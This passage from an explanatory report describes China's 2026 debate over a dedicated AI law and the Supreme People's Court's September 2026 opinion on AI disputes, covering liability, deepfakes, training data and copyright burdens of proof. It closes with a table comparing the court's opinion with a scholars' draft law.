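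Other speakers focused on gaps that a statute could fill. Yu Jihong, president of Beijing Normal University, wanted rules on responsibility for agents' decisions, algorithm transparency and cross-border data, within a system that grades risks and adjusts over time. One company representative proposed that liability should follow the user's authorisation. China National Radio's *以良法善治 护航智能向善* (2026) explains that when a user delegates a purchase to an agent, which then uses a shopping platform, each party in the chain would be liable for its own part.

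The foreign speakers took positions similar to those in the Chinese debate. Renata Mielli, an adviser to Brazil's science minister, said that Brazil's existing data and consumer laws were not enough for AI. The Lao deputy minister Keovisouk Solaphom preferred to review existing laws before deciding where new ones were needed.

Wu Shenkuo, who had praised China's flexible approach at the Hefei forum, argued for combining soft law with binding law. Soft law means guidance without legal force, such as ethical principles and voluntary standards. According to 光明网's *法治护航智能向善* (2026), Wu made three proposals:

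- use laws, industry standards and governance mechanisms together;
- supervise AI flexibly, adjusting as it changes;
- coordinate Chinese rules with international ones.

Standards could supply the technical details and change more often than a statute, which addresses the worry that a statute would quickly become outdated. But the binding rules could equally be set out in several narrow laws, so whether China needs a single statute remains open.

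### What the Supreme People's Court has settled

Courts have to decide the cases people bring, whether or not the legislature has passed an AI law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes. The court states in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) that China has no dedicated AI law, so it based the opinion on existing laws such as the Civil Code, the Copyright Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

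The basic rule is liability for fault. Under the opinion, a person or company that causes harm with AI is liable only if it was at fault, unless a law clearly provides for strict liability or presumes fault. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) sets out several applications:

- Using AI to create and publish a recognisable likeness of someone without consent infringes that person's rights. So does training a model on someone's voice without consent to produce a recognisable imitation.
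- If a chatbot generates a defamatory statement, its provider is liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim gives notice.
- Developers may generally train models on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has clearly refused. They need consent if the effect on the person is significant.
- Sellers who use algorithms to set unreasonably different prices are liable for the damage this causes. This gives overcharged customers clearer support in court than the Algorithm Provisions do.

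The opinion also covers accidents involving driver-assistance systems. If a car defect and a driver error together cause harm, the victim can claim against the driver, the manufacturer and the seller, according to CCTV's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026).

In copyright cases, the opinion makes it easier to sue a developer. The copyright owner first has to show that the AI produced the disputed content and that it is substantially similar to the original work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model operates. Li Jian, a senior judge, told China Youth Daily that outsiders cannot obtain this evidence themselves (*最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, 2026).

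The scholars' draft would change some of these rules and answer two questions that the court left open.

| Question | Scholars' draft | Court opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove fault? | The provider, if the AI is critical | Normally the injured person, unless a law presumes fault |
| May developers train on copyrighted works without permission? | Yes, if the purpose is different, the use does not unreasonably harm the owner, and they credit the source | Left open |
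| Can AI output have copyright? | Yes, if it meets the usual conditions, depending on the user's contribution | Left open |
| Is free open-source AI exempt? | Yes, from the whole law | Courts may find no liability for free code modules if the supplier has disclosed their functions and safety risks |

The first row shows most clearly what a statute could add. Under the opinion's rule, courts need a basis in law to presume that a provider was at fault, so only the legislature could introduce the draft's special rule for critical AI.

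The court left the copyright questions open because, Li said, opinions differed widely during drafting. It plans to guide judges through reference cases and written answers to their questions until it has enough experience to set a rule, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026). For now, if a company trains a model on an illustrator's pictures without permission, the illustrator can sue, but there is no settled rule on whether the training was lawful.
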